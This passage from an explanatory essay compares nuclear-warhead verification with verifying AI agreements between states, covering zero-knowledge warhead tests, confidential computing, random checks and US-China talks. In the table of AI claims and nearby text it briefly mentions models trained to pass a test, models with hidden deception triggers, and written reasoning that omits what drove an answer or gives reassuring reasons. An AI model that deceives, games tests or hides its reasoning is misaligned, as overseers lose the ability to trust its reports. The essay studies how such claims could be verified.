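The trade-off is probably not the only obstacle. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which the New Books Network summarises, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

### When permitted and forbidden uses look alike

Inspectors have a harder job when a weapon resembles something that the agreement allows. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article about verifying AI agreements, takes two ideas from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armies and industries use the technology, and therefore how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across. The combinations lead to different kinds of agreement:

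| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites can do much of the checking | Warships: spies can do much of it, or inspectors with restricted access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accept intrusive inspections because little else is on site | Biotechnology: inspectors would need wide access and would see too much |

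Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To rule out weapons, an inspector would need to see much of the factory, including valuable processes unrelated to weapons. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, though Daley notes that disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed.

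The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched space rockets and nuclear missiles from similar pads, so American officials wanted inspectors on the ground. Once the missiles were in underground silos, officials could distinguish them from space rockets using satellites. Military and civilian spacecraft have become harder to distinguish, because one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it.

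### Comparing warheads without looking inside

A treaty requiring states to dismantle nuclear warheads would pose an extreme form of the trade-off. The inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the owner cannot let her see how it works. Earlier inspection designs measured the warhead and used an "information barrier", equipment meant to keep the sensitive data from the inspector. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make an inspection system much more complex and harder to certify. Each side also has to worry that the other has tampered with the electronics.

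*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, proposes never recording the secret. The inspector compares the test object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A source fires neutrons through each object at an array of detectors that form bubbles when hit. More neutrons get through the thin parts than the thick ones, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the object, like an X-ray.

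To prevent this, the owner secretly loads the detectors with bubbles beforehand, in a pattern that is the negative of the reference warhead's picture. Where the warhead lets few neutrons through, the owner adds many bubbles, and where it lets many through, the owner adds few. The inspector sees only the totals. With invented counts and a target of 5,000, which is the figure in the researchers' simulations, two of the detectors might show:

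| Detector | Loaded beforehand | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a false warhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a thick part | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| Behind a thin part | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

A real warhead gives a count of about 5,000 at every point. The inspector could have predicted this before the test, so she learns nothing about the design from it. The counts vary randomly by about √5,000 ≈ 71, whichever part of the warhead is in front of the detector, provided that the owner's preloaded counts vary randomly in the same way. Otherwise, the amount of variation would reveal the thickness. The false warhead is missing material from its thick part, so 300 extra neutrons get through. That is more than four times the normal variation, so the inspector would notice it.

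The owner might try to hide the difference by loading one array with the negative of the false warhead. But the inspector decides at random which array goes with which object, so half the time she will put the array meant for the false warhead behind the reference warhead, and the totals will not be flat. Glaser (2015) puts her confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The exact chance of catching this trick within five rounds is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%.

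The test shows only that two objects match, so a fake warhead would pass if the reference were a matching fake. The inspector could choose the reference herself from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm them with fakes. An honest owner also has to align the warhead carefully, because if it sat slightly crooked in front of the detectors, the totals would no longer be flat and the inspector would see traces of its outline.

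A later paper, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), showed by experiment that the method works with real detectors. A matching object gave the flat result, with about as much noise as the researchers could account for. They tested changed objects at a target of 1,200 bubbles. Random variation at that count is about 3% of the total, compared with 1.4% at 5,000, so small changes are harder to detect. The researchers wanted further tests with more bubbles, other neutron energies and the special nuclear materials found in real weapons.

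Other researchers have proposed variants. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) uses slower neutrons to examine the weapon's nuclear material, which may be a hollow sphere. Its results come from simulations, which leave open how much small differences between genuine warheads of one type would spoil the comparison or leak information. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, describes a system that would check an object's structure and composition together. None of these studies demonstrates the method on warheads under a treaty, but they show that a state could prove an important claim about a weapon without explaining anything about it.

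### Which claims about AI leave traces?

A warhead is a physical object that stays the same between one test and the next. An AI model is a file that someone can copy or alter in minutes, so a rival can check some claims about AI much more easily than others:

| Claim | What a rival could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| "We have at most 100,000 advanced chips" | Sales records, chip inventories, power use | Hide a data centre |
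| "We trained no model above the agreed size" | Logs of what the chips did | Split the work among sites, or train more efficiently |
| "This model failed a test of weapons knowledge" | A repeat of the test on the same file | Train the model for the test, or use a different one |
| "We use this model only for civilian work" | Some of the computations at declared sites | Copy the model to a military computer |
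| "This model would never deceive you" | Only how it behaves in particular tests | Hide the conditions that trigger deception |

The claims near the top concern chips and electricity, which are hard to hide in large amounts. Those near the bottom concern a model's purpose or reasoning. An explanation can't replace the missing evidence for these claims, because a language model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, as the experiments with hints showed. A state could also train a model to give reassuring reasons.

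Even a large training run may finish quickly. If a run takes 100 days on 10,000 chips, it could in principle take ten days on 100,000, so a monthly inspection might miss it. Daley points out that a rival who detects a run after its owner has trained and copied the model gains information but gets no warning.

Training computation is also only a rough measure of danger. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, a training run a quarter of the permitted size could match today's largest permitted run within two years. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities if its owner lets it compute for longer before answering. A limit on training would not cover that additional computation.

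### What an AI agreement could verify, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would take years of preparation. Detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would remain very hard to verify. The report also finds that research and policy decisions made now could reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

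To avoid underestimating the problem, they make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly, so the same chips could soon produce much more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

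On these assumptions, they compare what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
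| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The change from "no" to "yes" for data centres depends on equipment that states would first have to build and install. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how it could work. As a state's chips run, special hardware records cryptographic commitments to their computations. Later, the state takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard and inspect. The commitments show whether it has brought the right data. A program there then checks whether the computations followed the rules, and only its result leaves the building.

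Harack prefers programs to human inspectors because people remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a program's code and confirm that it keeps only the information it needs. The rival may also need to keep some of its test questions secret, for the same reason that a bank's examiner does.

Some of this technology is already on sale. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used such methods to run an agreed program on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep out the United States or China. He estimates that a more complete system would take "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking.

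He also suggests that developers could use confidential computing to show that their models will not lie to customers and regulators in their written reasoning. But the technology can only show that a particular model passed a particular test, and the model might still lie in situations the test did not cover.

Each state may be unwilling to rely on chips that the other has handled. Engineers are drafting a design in which the two sides' computers exchange data only as pulses of light through glass, so their electronics never touch. Each side would use its own chips to repeat a random sample of the data centre's work. The design is better suited to running models that answer separate questions than to training them, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly.

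Random checks are good at showing that only a small share of the work breaks the rules. If 300 checks find no violation, the rival can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the work is forbidden. But in a country with a million chips, 1% is 10,000 chips, enough for the 100-day run in the earlier example. Lowering that limit from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks with no violations. Checks at declared data centres would not find a secret one, so states would still need satellites, spies and records of chip sales.

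### Why better monitoring might not produce an agreement

Daley, writing in August 2026, tests these ideas on an imagined treaty between the United States and China. Each state would have to announce any training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. This would give each state warning of what the other was doing, without stopping either from building more capable models. Both might want that warning if neither expected a small lead to last. But a state that thought a lead could bring a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

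Even if records of chip use omit the details of each run, a rival might combine them with satellite images, power consumption data and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Better AI would help the rival detect forbidden runs, but it would also help the rival draw these other conclusions, including from records stored years earlier. The inspected state therefore has a reason to provide less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the rival to ask for more access.

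Technical evidence cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement showed how many inspections would be enough. The governments also disagreed about other terms, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to use the same kind of doubt by presenting every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify the treaty.

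He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the monitor collected and kept. He reports that recent work has measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, which is far from protecting a whole treaty against a hostile intelligence service. He also proposes that experts from both countries test the equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

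Harack and his colleagues are therefore best read as estimating how long the engineering might take if governments decided to pay for it. The neutral data centre addresses some of Daley's worries about leaks, because the rival receives only the result of an agreed check, but it leaves open his question about who decides that the remaining doubt is small enough.

### Would explaining military AI reassure a rival?

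Some researchers hope that states can reassure each other by being more open about their military AI. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) recommends that states voluntarily report on their military AI and what they have done to keep it safe, explainable and under human control. Marijan argues that such reports would reassure other states that there are "no secret destabilizing programs". She is right to worry about misunderstandings. If a drone crosses a border because its software misread a landmark, the other side may take it for the start of an attack.

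Explanations can help the people who build a military system. If a targeting program mistakes a bus for a tank, an engineer who learns which features misled it can correct the fault. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explanations matter much less to the soldiers who use the system. Soldiers need to predict when a system will work or fail, and they can learn this through training. He compares such systems to animals in combat roles, since handlers can work safely with an animal without being able to explain everything it does. He also warns that an explanation may make soldiers trust a system too much.

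Wood assumes that everyone who develops and uses the system is acting in good faith. A state's own engineers can normally rely on this because they want the same thing as their army. They can also test each explanation against the program itself. A rival has neither advantage, so it may receive a convincing account of a cautious targeting program while the drones at the border run a different one. Even a demonstration on a real drone proves little, since the owner can install different software afterward.

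Vasile proposes that an ally test a partner's targeting model on 10,000 images. The ally would learn how that model behaves, but not whether the partner's weapons use it. To find out, inspectors would have to pick weapons at random, read their software and return often enough to notice any changes. They would also learn about the weapons' sensors, radios and weaknesses, which helps explain why Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of effort.

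A faithful explanation could be dangerous to give. If a state revealed that its system identifies tanks mainly by the heat of their engines, its rival would know what to disguise. The state would prefer an explanation that sounds reassuring and cannot help an attacker, and such an explanation is likely to be vague. A bank has a similar problem with applicants who might game its model, but they are not a military threat.

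Promises of human control are hard to check as well. Marijan cites journalists' accounts that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system recommended, often only to confirm that the target was a man. Israel has not published its procedures, so outsiders don't know how typical this was. If the accounts are right, a report that a human had approved every strike would have been true but revealed little about how much control the humans had.

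Some of Marijan's other proposals are more promising because they do not depend on explaining the software. She suggests that states warn each other about major tests and report accidents through a secure channel. Even a message that is easy to fake can be informative when the two sides have a common interest, and here neither wants to start a war by mistake. A state that had attacked deliberately might call it an accident too, so a report would be more convincing if the state recalled its other drones as well, a move its rival can watch for on radar. Rivals could also agree to keep autonomous drones a certain distance from a border. Each side could check this without knowing what software the drones used, but would discover a violation only when it happened.

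### The talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange is due by November.

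The two governments have announced a channel and further talks, but no limit on chips, training runs or weapons, so there is not yet a promise that either side could verify. The channel could still be useful in the way Marijan describes, by letting a state quickly tell its rival that an alarming event was an accident. Whether the rival believed the message would depend on what it could see for itself.

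To reach an agreement like the one Daley imagined five weeks earlier, the two countries would have to decide which chips to cover, how large a run must be before it has to be reported, who would manage the joint body and what would count as a serious breach. They could begin joint tests of monitoring equipment before settling any of these questions, and the dialogue would be an obvious place to arrange the tests.
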